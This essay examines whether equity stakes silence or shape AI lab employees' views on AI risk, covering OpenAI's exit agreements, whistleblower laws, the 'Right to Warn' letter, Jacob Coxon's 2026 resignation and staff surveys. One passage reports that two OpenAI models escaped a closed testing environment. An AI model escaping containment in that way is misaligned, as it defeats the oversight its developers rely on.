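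Kokotajlo kept his vested units in the end, because OpenAI's message of 23 May covered people who had refused to sign as well as those who had signed. But he couldn't have counted on this in April, when nobody outside the company was discussing the agreements. His refusal to sign is therefore good evidence of what he was willing to lose.

Despite his refusal, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI. He could call the company reckless, but he couldn't necessarily reveal the internal information that had led him to think so.

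### The "Right to Warn" letter and the securities complaint

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously, support open criticism, and stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks. They also asked companies not to retaliate against critics by interfering with their vested financial benefits, which would cover excluding them from tender offers as well as cancelling their equity.

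The group included nine current and former OpenAI employees. Kokotajlo said the current employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. OpenAI had dropped its threat to vested equity two weeks earlier, but current employees could still lose unvested equity, promotions or their jobs.

The public allegations accompanying the letter contained few details. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the New York Times report, about a test of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India, and Microsoft disputed it at the time. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might be why the allegations seemed thin. The signatories complained that such agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They may also have had few specific incidents to report and worried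 mainly about OpenAI's general direction.

In July 2024, it emerged that whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which forbids companies to obstruct reports of possible securities violations. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies safeguarded employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

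The 2024 release only partly supports the complaint. It required departing employees to get the chief operating officer's written consent before disclosing confidential information, but it also let them give information to federal agencies. An employee who read only the consent clause might well have kept quiet. The release also made employees waive any money they might recover when an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. Lawyers could argue about whether that included an SEC reward, since the SEC pays rewards from its own fund. The whistleblowers also complained about other OpenAI agreements, whose wording may have been different.

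That summer, OpenAI changed its tender offer rules so that current and former employees could sell equity on the same terms. In May, a spokesperson had told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked. However, OpenAI had reportedly let former employees sell only $2 million of equity in a tender offer, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

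Anthropic also had to explain its own agreements. In July 2024 co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but that some people had signed non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. Anthropic had begun removing those terms in June. McCandlish added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company wouldn't enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns. Someone who refused to sign would have lost severance pay rather than equity she had already earned, so the pressure was weaker than at OpenAI. But the terms could have had the same effect on what outsiders heard.

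### What whistleblower laws cover

Both companies changed their terms voluntarily and could reverse the changes unless a contract or a law prevented it. Much of what worries AI researchers is legal, and Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who represented the letter's signatories without charge, told the New York Times that whistleblower protections had typically covered reports of illegal activity.

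California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars frontier labs from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and from making contracts that prevent such reports. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The same protections apply to reports that a lab has broken SB 53, and the law requires large labs to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns.

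These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A release evaluator would qualify, but an engineer like Ruth, who discovers a problem while working on something else, might not. To be protected, the employee also has to report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone suitable inside the company, and SB 53 doesn't give employees a right to tell a journalist.

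SB 53 doesn't mention equity. Cancelling an evaluator's vested shares because she had gone to the attorney general would presumably count as retaliation. But a lab that made departing employees promise not to criticise it in public might still comply with the law, as long as the promise allowed reports to the authorities, as OpenAI's 2024 release agreement already did.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job, and it would cover reports of substantial dangers to public safety even if the company had broken no law. It would forbid retaliation against people after their employment ends, which should include threats to their vested shares or their place in a tender offer. Companies could not use contracts or compulsory arbitration to remove these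 rights. But the bill, like SB 53, protects reports to the government or within the company, so it wouldn't clearly protect a social media post like Jacob Coxon's.

European law protects reports to a wider range of recipients. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects current and former workers, as well as shareholders, from retaliation that includes financial loss, and they can't sign these rights away. It also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act. An employee's equity should therefore be safe if she reports such a breach, but the directive protects her much less if she reports a danger that the act permits. It also offers limited help to the labs' American staff, who would need European law to apply to their employment or an American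 court to take account of it.

### How many people stayed silent

The documents show that OpenAI could use vested equity to restrict what former employees said, and the e-mails show that it used the threat of losing that equity to get departing employees to sign. It is much harder to tell how many people would have spoken out without these restrictions.

OpenAI said it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but that doesn't show that the threat of cancellation had no effect. If every departing employee signed the agreement and then kept quiet, the company would have had no reason to cancel anything.

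*Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI* estimates that over 500 people may have signed such agreements. OpenAI used non-disparagement terms as early as 2017, before it gave staff equity, so some of these people can't have faced a threat to theirs. When the post appeared, about a week after OpenAI's message, only five people had publicly confirmed that the company had released them. The post concludes that OpenAI probably hadn't released everyone. It raises particular concern about former staff working on AI policy or safety evaluations, since they might have to judge OpenAI in public.

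Piper disagreed. She had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the release and many more after it. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed since 2019 and not received the message. She was not surprised that most people said nothing in public. One former employee gave another reason for the silence. Their release covered only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, so they thought they still could not mention that the agreement existed, and they wrote to OpenAI for permission before saying anything.

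Another commenter had signed the release before working at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They could not recall the financial penalties affecting their decisions, and had assumed that the agreement didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. They thought signing probably had some effect, because they wanted labs to trust them to keep their word. But they considered other pressures more important, especially confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power over colleagues and collaborators, and researchers' wish to seem neutral.

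This account is one person's memory, and that person had sold all their OpenAI equity the year before to avoid a conflict of interest. Someone who still had $2 million in units might have felt differently. But the account is consistent with Drake Thomas's view that equity is a minor influence on employees.

The small number of former employees who criticised OpenAI after the May 2024 release can't show how many the threat to their equity had silenced. If the threat had been the main thing keeping them quiet, many should have started criticising OpenAI once the company withdrew it. Only a small fraction of the 500 did, some in the June letter and 12 in a brief filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in April 2025. However, the release left the confidentiality agreements in place, many former employees still owned units whose value a scandal could reduce, and others may have had no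 complaint.

Even if the agreements silenced few people, they misled outsiders about everyone else who left. Suppose that a quarter of leavers had serious concerns about safety, and that half of those would have spoken publicly if they were free to. An outsider who believed that leavers could speak freely would then estimate a 14% chance that a silent leaver had serious concerns. If the agreement kept everyone silent, the actual chance would be 25%. The secrecy clause made this mistake hard to avoid, because leavers couldn't tell anyone that they had promised not to criticise the company.

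## Cases where lab employees acted for or against their financial interest

In November 2023, about 740 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to resign unless the board brought back Sam Altman. Many of them also stood to lose a lot of money if he didn't return, so greed and loyalty explain the threat equally well. Cases in which employees' convictions conflicted with their financial interests are more informative but rarer.

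### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit removed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman resigned as president the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to both men and then to any employee who wanted to follow them. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

OpenAI's staff had been waiting for a tender offer in which investors led by Thrive Capital would buy employees' units at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times what it had been at the start of the year. Press reports put the sale at up to $1 billion, or about $1.3 million per employee if current staff had sold equal amounts. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

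The employees risked little money by threatening to resign. If most of an employee's colleagues left, her units would be nearly worthless whether she stayed or not, and Microsoft had offered to match her pay. If the threat worked, the sale would go ahead. The staff as a group therefore had a strong financial reason to sign.

Each employee had a much weaker financial reason to sign than the staff had as a group, because one more signature barely changed the chance of Altman's return. An employee who refused when nearly everyone around her had signed could have lost friends and perhaps her standing with Altman, who might soon be back as chief executive. Some employees later told reporters that they had felt pressure to sign and had never wanted to work at Microsoft.

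Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that people inside the company had come to believe they had two options, Altman's immediate return or the company's destruction. Some were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, she said, while others loved their team or feared for their jobs. She also thought people were afraid to oppose Altman. Toner had an interest in an explanation that didn't blame the board, but she still treated money as one of several motives.

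The board had also given employees good reasons to distrust it. It didn't explain its decision in any detail, even to senior managers. According to the signatories, the directors told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Someone with no units might have concluded that these directors shouldn't be in charge. The board also hadn't asked staff to choose between money and safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the removal followed a breakdown in trust, not a concern about product safety or the pace of development.

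Recent hires offer a rough test of the tender offer's importance. OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023, so about half of its staff in November had been there for less than a year and, under the one-year cliff, had no vested units to sell. Even if all of the 30 or so people who didn't sign were recent hires, more than 90% of recent hires signed. The prospect of cash within weeks can't explain their signatures, although the value of their unvested units also depended on the company's survival.

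Ilya Sutskever acted first against his financial interest and then in line with it. As a co-founder he presumably had a large holding, but he voted to remove Altman just before a sale that would have let him turn some of it into cash. Three days later he signed the staff letter and said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, though he may have signed simply to save a company he had helped to found. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly about it either way.

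### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also didn't think private companies should be making such decisions alone. He said he was leaving the industry.

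Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that equity there starts to vest after six (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). If his grant followed the usual four-year schedule, an eighth of it would have vested in November. If the grant were worth $4 million, for example, he would have earned $500,000 by staying two more months, and received it at about the time the company listed.

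Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, after a decade there, so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Jan Leike had been at OpenAI for more than three years when he resigned in 2024 and complained that the company was putting products ahead of safety. Both cases fit the idea that people find it easier to leave once they have money, but neither man has said that this was his reason.

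Leike then joined Anthropic, which investors valued at around $18 billion at the time. Any equity he received on joining has probably grown faster than the OpenAI units he kept or gave up. A resignation on principle can turn out profitable, so the fairest measure of a sacrifice is what the person expected to lose when they decided to leave.

Coxon said he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation, but he still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked for most of the three years. That equity may have helped him afford to resign without any vested Anthropic shares. It also gave him a reason to harm Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. But he accused both companies in the same sentence, and suggested that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving the models' capabilities. A ban would probably have reduced the value of his OpenAI shares, so his public position went against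 his remaining financial interest.

Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His account of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he meant that joining the race was itself irresponsible. Either way, he gave evidence of what people at the labs believe and the pressure they are under, but not of a particular breach of the rules.

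His critics focused on his experience and his publicity. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account, mentions complaints that he had been at Anthropic for only six weeks and a report that he had joined in July. Neither fits his statement to Axios that he was two months from vesting, because someone who joined in July would have been about four months away. The critics are right that his time there was short and that his job was to train models, not to make them safe.

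Sceptics also found that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts focused on AI policy had shared the post within 15 minutes. paddo regards this as an ordinary press embargo. It does show that Coxon wanted a large audience, and attention can be a motive too. But a researcher who wanted only attention could have waited two months and collected his shares first. Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that Coxon hadn't told the public what to do about the danger, though his suggestion of a temporary ban partly answers this.

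### Colleagues who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

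Hubinger and Benton posted this about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, at a stage when companies usually ask their staff to say as little as possible. Both presumably own equity, so their post is evidence that owning shares is not enough to keep people quiet.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a third colleague, Samuel Marks, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." This also counts against motivated belief, because senior employees tend to have the most equity and should be the least concerned if money made people complacent. But they also know more about unreleased models, and many joined early because they were already worried, so their equity could still be making them somewhat less worried than they would otherwise be.

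It is also unclear whether such warnings cost shareholders anything. According to Axios, critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as the leading companies. The Axios reporters found this unconvincing because they had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the labs who sounded increasingly frightened. But a sincere warning can still impress investors, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing to go public at the time. An employee who says that AI might kill everyone may therefore risk less of her own money than one who reveals that her company's next model failed a test.

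Shareholders would find it harder to say that Anthropic should stop on its own, which is the remedy that would cost them the most. Hubinger didn't say so in his reply, and neither did Marks or Benton in the remarks the press quoted. Perhaps they think stopping would be useless because a less careful lab would take the lead.

Dario Amodei responded similarly. According to paddo, he told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The same day, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that the industry had lied about the risks for too long and that "we need to slow down". But he had written in an essay published the day before that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concludes that agreeing with Coxon did not require Amodei to give anything up.

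Amodei took some risk with investors by calling for a slowdown weeks before a listing. But he accepted the part of Coxon's argument that would cost shareholders little and rejected the part that would cost them a lot. If a ban had cut Anthropic's value by 20%, a co-founder with $19.9 billion would have lost about $4 billion. Amodei's stated reason, that authoritarian governments might build the technology instead, would lead someone with no shares to the same position. Equity may have more effect on which solutions people accept than on how dangerous they think AI is. A survey that asked lab employees only about the danger would miss such an effect.

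Coxon has continued to campaign. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on the day of the listing, he spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves.

### Letters about regulation

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged California governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required companies that spent over $100 million training a model to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue them if they failed to take reasonable care and a disaster followed. Newsom vetoed it.

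The signatories took different risks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so their employees contradicted their employers by signing. Anthropic had told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Fortune (2024) describes the company as having backed it. Anthropic employees who signed were therefore close to their employer's position.

Little of the risk of signing the letter came through the share price, because one more signature could barely change the bill's chances. Employees would probably have worried more about how their managers and colleagues might treat them afterwards, especially while their unvested equity depended on keeping their jobs. Some employees accepted that risk and signed, but many signatories had already left their companies and no longer faced it.

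A much larger letter followed in July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment. Lichtenberg reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. According to the newsletter Noahpinion, both companies' official accounts posted messages of support, and Altman told an interviewer the same day that the industry might have to pace development.

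Signing this letter therefore took less courage than signing the one in 2024. A slowdown across all labs would also cost shareholders less than one lab stopping alone. Still, the signatories, some of whom had billions of dollars at stake, asked for something most investors presumably didn't want.

Most employees didn't sign the letter. The 1,100 signatories came from several companies, and even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only about a fifth of its staff. Some of the other employees may have disagreed with the letter or never seen it. Some may have agreed but kept quiet, and nobody outside the labs can tell how many.

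### Political gifts and a private journal

Lab founders and employees have also given money to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections), began in August 2025 and opposes state AI laws it considers too strict. Its largest backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as well as OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave it $25 million in 2025. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has called AI regulation "the foundation of a new totalitarianism". Fortune noted that the firm had invested in OpenAI and xAI.

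A gift of this size can make financial sense for someone rich enough. Suppose a founder owns $10 billion of a lab's shares and expects a strict law to reduce their value by 5%, or $500 million. A $25 million gift pays for itself if it makes the law at least 5 percentage points less likely. Brockman has presented his political giving as a way to serve OpenAI's mission, and he could sincerely believe that strict state laws would do harm. Both his financial interest and his stated view would give him reason to make the gift, so we can't tell from the gift which mattered more.

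In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The money came from the company, so it very slightly reduced the value of every employee's shares, whether or not the employee agreed with the gift. Under the regulatory-capture argument, the gift might also benefit Anthropic if the rules the group wants are harder on its competitors.

Small personal gifts are better evidence of conviction. Employees of several frontier labs gave to the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law and whom Leading the Future had chosen as its first target. Federal law limited each person to $3,500 per election. An engineer can't expect a gift of that size to change the price of her shares, so she presumably gives because she wants the candidate to win. The same reasoning applies to gifts to candidates who oppose regulation.

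Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit purpose. The case went to trial in 2026, and the court records give more direct evidence of a founder's private thinking. They include a journal that Brockman, another co-founder, kept in 2017, while the founders were discussing whether to create a for-profit company. In it he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, and worried that it would be wrong to take the non-profit away from Musk. OpenAI objected that Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal out of context. It also said that Musk had wanted majority ownership himself and had said he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars.

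A private journal is better evidence of motive than a press statement because its writer isn't trying to persuade anyone. The entries show that at least one leader was thinking about a personal fortune six years before the staff letter, when OpenAI had no product or shares. They don't show that the leader chose a riskier policy to get rich, because the founders were discussing who would own and control OpenAI, and the entries don't concern the safety of any model.

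### People who leave no public record

Outsiders can't see when an employee puts off resigning until her shares vest, or removes a worrying paragraph from a memo. Suppose two labs each have 100 employees with serious concerns about safety. At the first, five want to speak publicly and all five do. At the second, 50 want to, but 45 stay silent because they decide they have too much money at stake. Outsiders see five critics at each lab and might conclude that equity has the same effect at both.

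Press coverage makes the sample even less representative, because giving up a fortune is more newsworthy than staying for the money. Even similar resignations get very different amounts of attention. Lichtenberg compares the enormous audience for Coxon's post with the 6.1 million views of Leike's "nearly identical" one in 2024. He suggests that public anger about data centres had made people receptive to Coxon's post, and that people tend to find a claim more believable the more often they see it. The difference in reach is almost no evidence of which of them had risked more, or of how many of their colleagues agreed.

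The people who do speak also tend to hold extreme views. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, thought a catastrophe more likely than not, and Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A colleague who puts the risk at 3% and has a mortgage would presumably give money more weight. Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up large sums, or were ready to, so their cases show that strong conviction can outweigh equity, but not how equity affects people with milder doubts.

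The November 2023 letter largely avoids this problem, because almost everyone at OpenAI had to decide whether to sign. But only about 30 people didn't sign, and nobody has published how much equity they had.

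## Whether the shares or the choice of people explain lab employees' views

Surveys can reach employees who never resign, sign a letter or talk to a journalist. They show that lab staff expect far more from AI over the next few years than the public does. This may be an incentive effect, in which the money staff have at stake in their shares changes their judgement, or a selection effect, in which people who already expect more from AI are more likely to join or stay. Someone who thinks powerful AI is fifty years away has little reason to spend a career trying to build it, and may never have applied to a lab.

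Two other explanations don't involve money. Employees use unreleased models, so they may know more than the public. They also work among people who expect powerful AI soon, and may have picked up that opinion from them.

AI researchers themselves give all four explanations. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people to an interview in August and September 2025. Only 25 agreed, including seven current and four former employees of frontier labs, and nine researchers at universities. Most of the lab researchers saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research, while the academics more often saw major obstacles.

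Some interviewees attributed lab employees' views to selection, since "deep believers" often leave universities for the labs. A former lab researcher thought first-hand experience mattered more, because people inside had seen objections repeatedly turn out to be false. Others said lab leaders encourage staff to discuss AI that improves itself. The sceptics pointed out that labs answer to investors and so gain by exaggerating.

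Academics aren't a neutral comparison group, because they are under pressure too. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that anyone who raises such scenarios at a university risks being treated as a crackpot. The four former lab researchers had mixed views. A larger sample of former lab researchers would be useful, because they have worked inside a lab but no longer depend on it for a job.

### What Anthropic's staff expect by 2030

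Anthropic's poll of its own staff is the largest published poll of lab employees. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of responding staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, Anthropic questioned 1,334 employees from every department between 9 and 12 August, and Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults later that month. Both groups estimated when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, whether or not anyone used it for them.

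Fore put Anthropic's headcount at more than 2,500 that August, and it was about 5,300 by the time of the listing. That means somewhere between a quarter and half of the staff answered. Employees who were too busy or too disaffected to reply may think differently from the rest.

The two polls also differed in small ways. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those people out. Counting them would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff couldn't choose "don't know", though they could skip a question. Morning Consult questioned a panel of volunteers and weighted their answers to match the adult population, while Anthropic didn't weight its staff's answers.

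The groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future, including the future of their own jobs. Employed adults thought on average that AI would be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff thought 75%.

Sacher and colleagues also found that 26% of adults who use AI at work said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. This supports the idea that employees expect more from AI because they have seen it do more. But AI is especially good at programming, and labs employ many programmers. Software engineers at ordinary companies who use AI all day would make a better comparison group than the public.

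Selection alone could produce the whole gap if people who expect a Nobel-level discovery are about 16 times as likely as others to end up working at Anthropic. That ratio is easy to believe for a company with a few thousand employees, nearly all of whom chose to work on AI. The shares could also have produced part of the gap, since shareholders would like to think the company's product will soon be very valuable. The survey doesn't show how much of the 52-point gap each explanation accounts for.

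News can also change such beliefs without changing anyone's wealth. When Morning Consult repeated the poll in late September, the public's figure had risen from 39% to 44%.

People can expect rapid progress without wanting it. Jacob Coxon and the most enthusiastic engineer at Anthropic would presumably both have been among the 91%.

### Views on danger and regulation

Researchers in industry and academia differ little or not at all in how dangerous they think AI is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which both groups gave a median 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction. Researchers in industry were slightly more hopeful about machines that outperform people at every task, giving a median 12.75% chance of an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among academics. Both groups gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

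This is only weak evidence against the idea that shares make people complacent, because "industry" includes many companies that aren't frontier labs, and most of the fortunes were made after the survey. Respondents who had thought more about the question also gave a higher estimate of the risk, 9% compared with 5%, and lab staff have presumably thought about it more than most researchers. That would tend to make lab staff more worried, which could mask any complacency caused by their shares.

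The wording of a question can affect the answers as much as the choice of people does. Fortune (2026) notes that in an earlier survey by the same research group, AI Impacts, the typical answer rose from 5% to 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI. The 10% figure is close to the one Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave in September.

Selection can have an even larger effect, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows. Before a discussion at Harvard, the audience gave an average chance of 50.5% that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad. AI researchers had given an average of 16.2% on a similar question. The wording and date differed, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who weren't worried didn't attend.

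Experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public. In surveys that Pew Research Center (2025) conducted in 2024, 56% of experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults, though both groups worried that the government would regulate AI too loosely. Among the experts, men were much more optimistic than women, so a lab that employs mostly men could look optimistic for that reason alone.

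There is less evidence on how fast people in different jobs want AI to develop. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals on this question. Most of the safety researchers wanted AI with general, human-like abilities to arrive eventually but not soon. The people in industry were more divided, and roughly a third of them preferred rapid development, but that is only about six people out of about 18.

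Field and colleagues asked interviewees about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers if an AI system crossed them. The interviewees disagreed about red lines, and a lab researcher objected that any fixed threshold might ban something harmless. But almost all of them favoured transparency rules, such as a duty to report progress towards automated research. One would expect equity to encourage this preference, because reporting costs a shareholder very little and a binding limit could cost a lot, but academics with no lab shares seem to have held it too.

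### Opinions from before the money

Shares can't have caused an opinion that someone published before owning any. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before they co-founded Anthropic. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by *To Vima*, Amodei and his sister Daniela lived in a group house in those years with Holden Karnofsky, who had founded a philanthropy linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and took the dangers of AI seriously early on.

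Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He gave the same estimate in 2023, nine years after Google bought the company.

This is good evidence that money didn't give the founders their views about danger and timing, but much weaker evidence about their views on what to do. The early writings don't discuss whether a company worth $1 trillion should stop training its next model, because no such company existed. Anthropic did promise in 2023 to pause on its own if necessary, but it dropped the promise when it was worth far more.

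Equity could also stop people from changing their minds. A founder who has believed since 2021 that careful people should build powerful AI might have given up that belief by now without $19.9 billion in shares, even though the money seems not to have affected their views. Writing down early what would count as going too far offers partial protection. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 has said they would quit if the company crossed any of the lines they had written down.

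Comparing early and late joiners is more informative. Early joiners own the most shares, so they should worry least if shares make people complacent. If who joins matters more, they should worry most, since Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Samuel Marks thought senior employees were the most concerned, but that is one person's impression, and no lab has published a poll of its staff by start date.

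Most people who have publicly changed their minds have moved against their financial interest. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had changed his mind while Google was still paying him. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, wrote when he left Anthropic that its staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to The Decoder.

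Such cases are a biased sample, because people who leave in protest write farewell posts, while employees who slowly stop worrying have no occasion to announce it. It is also hard to tell whether someone has changed their mind or only now feels free to state an old opinion. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities when he left, but he may have already held that opinion for a year.

Some changes of view that seem to come from owning shares could come from colleagues instead. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. An employee could pick up that fear from coworkers without owning any shares. Leaders have particular influence, and Fortune describes regular talks by Amodei that a large part of the company attends and a Slack channel where he posts his thoughts during the week. Leaders may increase staff's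 worry about AI's dangers as well as their sense of urgency, since one of the lab researchers Field interviewed said that leaders there brought up the dangers of self-improving AI without being asked.

### New recruits and the interview question

The mix of people who join a lab changes as the company grows. Joining Anthropic for the money would have been a strange bet in 2021 but was an obvious one by 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a stock market listing. Researchers also told Axios that they cared about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to work in their own way. Some wanted to earn what they could before AI took over part of their work, a financial motive that comes from believing in rapid progress.

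Anthropic has tried to screen for motive. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee, and Axios reports that one applicant was asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said that Anthropic suggests the questions to interviewers but doesn't fully script them.

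The question seems to be newer than the interview. Daniela Amodei has said Anthropic has had a culture interview since its first day, but two former employees said it didn't include this question in the past. Posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for workers, show that candidates were being asked it by 2025. Anthropic therefore seems to have added the question as its shares were becoming valuable.

A question like this works only while candidates don't know what the interviewer wants to hear. Suppose that 40 of every 100 applicants really would accept the loss, and that all 40 say so convincingly. If 15 of the other 60 sound just as convincing, 73% of those who pass are sincere. If the question becomes well known and 45 of the 60 learn to answer it convincingly, that share falls to 47%, little better than the 40% expected from picking applicants at random.

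Candidates have reason to prepare. Fore reports that some pay more than $4,000 for private coaching, and the press has now published the question. One person wrote on Blind that they had honestly answered that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. A candidate who admits to wanting money may be more useful in a safety dispute than one who has learned to hide it.

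Even a candidate who answers sincerely is predicting how they would act in a situation they have never been in. A graduate with no shares can easily imagine giving them up, but may find it harder three years later, with $10 million vested and a mortgage.

Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler now helps run an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he has a professional interest in the subject too.

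Hiring can change a company's culture even if no employee's opinions change. Suppose that 60% of Anthropic's first 1,000 employees came from the safety community, but only 20% of the next 4,300 did. The overall proportion would fall from 60% to 28%. An early employee would notice that meetings had changed and might well blame the money. That would be right in a way, because the money would have attracted the newcomers, but it wouldn't have altered anyone's judgement.

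### Following the same people over time

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the same employees the same questions several times and know what shares each of them owned. The table shows how an employee's views would change under each explanation.

| Explanation | After she starts work | After her shares jump in value |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Change more with a larger grant | Change more with a larger holding |
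| Selection | No change | No change |
| Inside knowledge | Change as she sees unreleased models | No change |
| Colleagues | Move towards her team's views | No change unless the team's views change |

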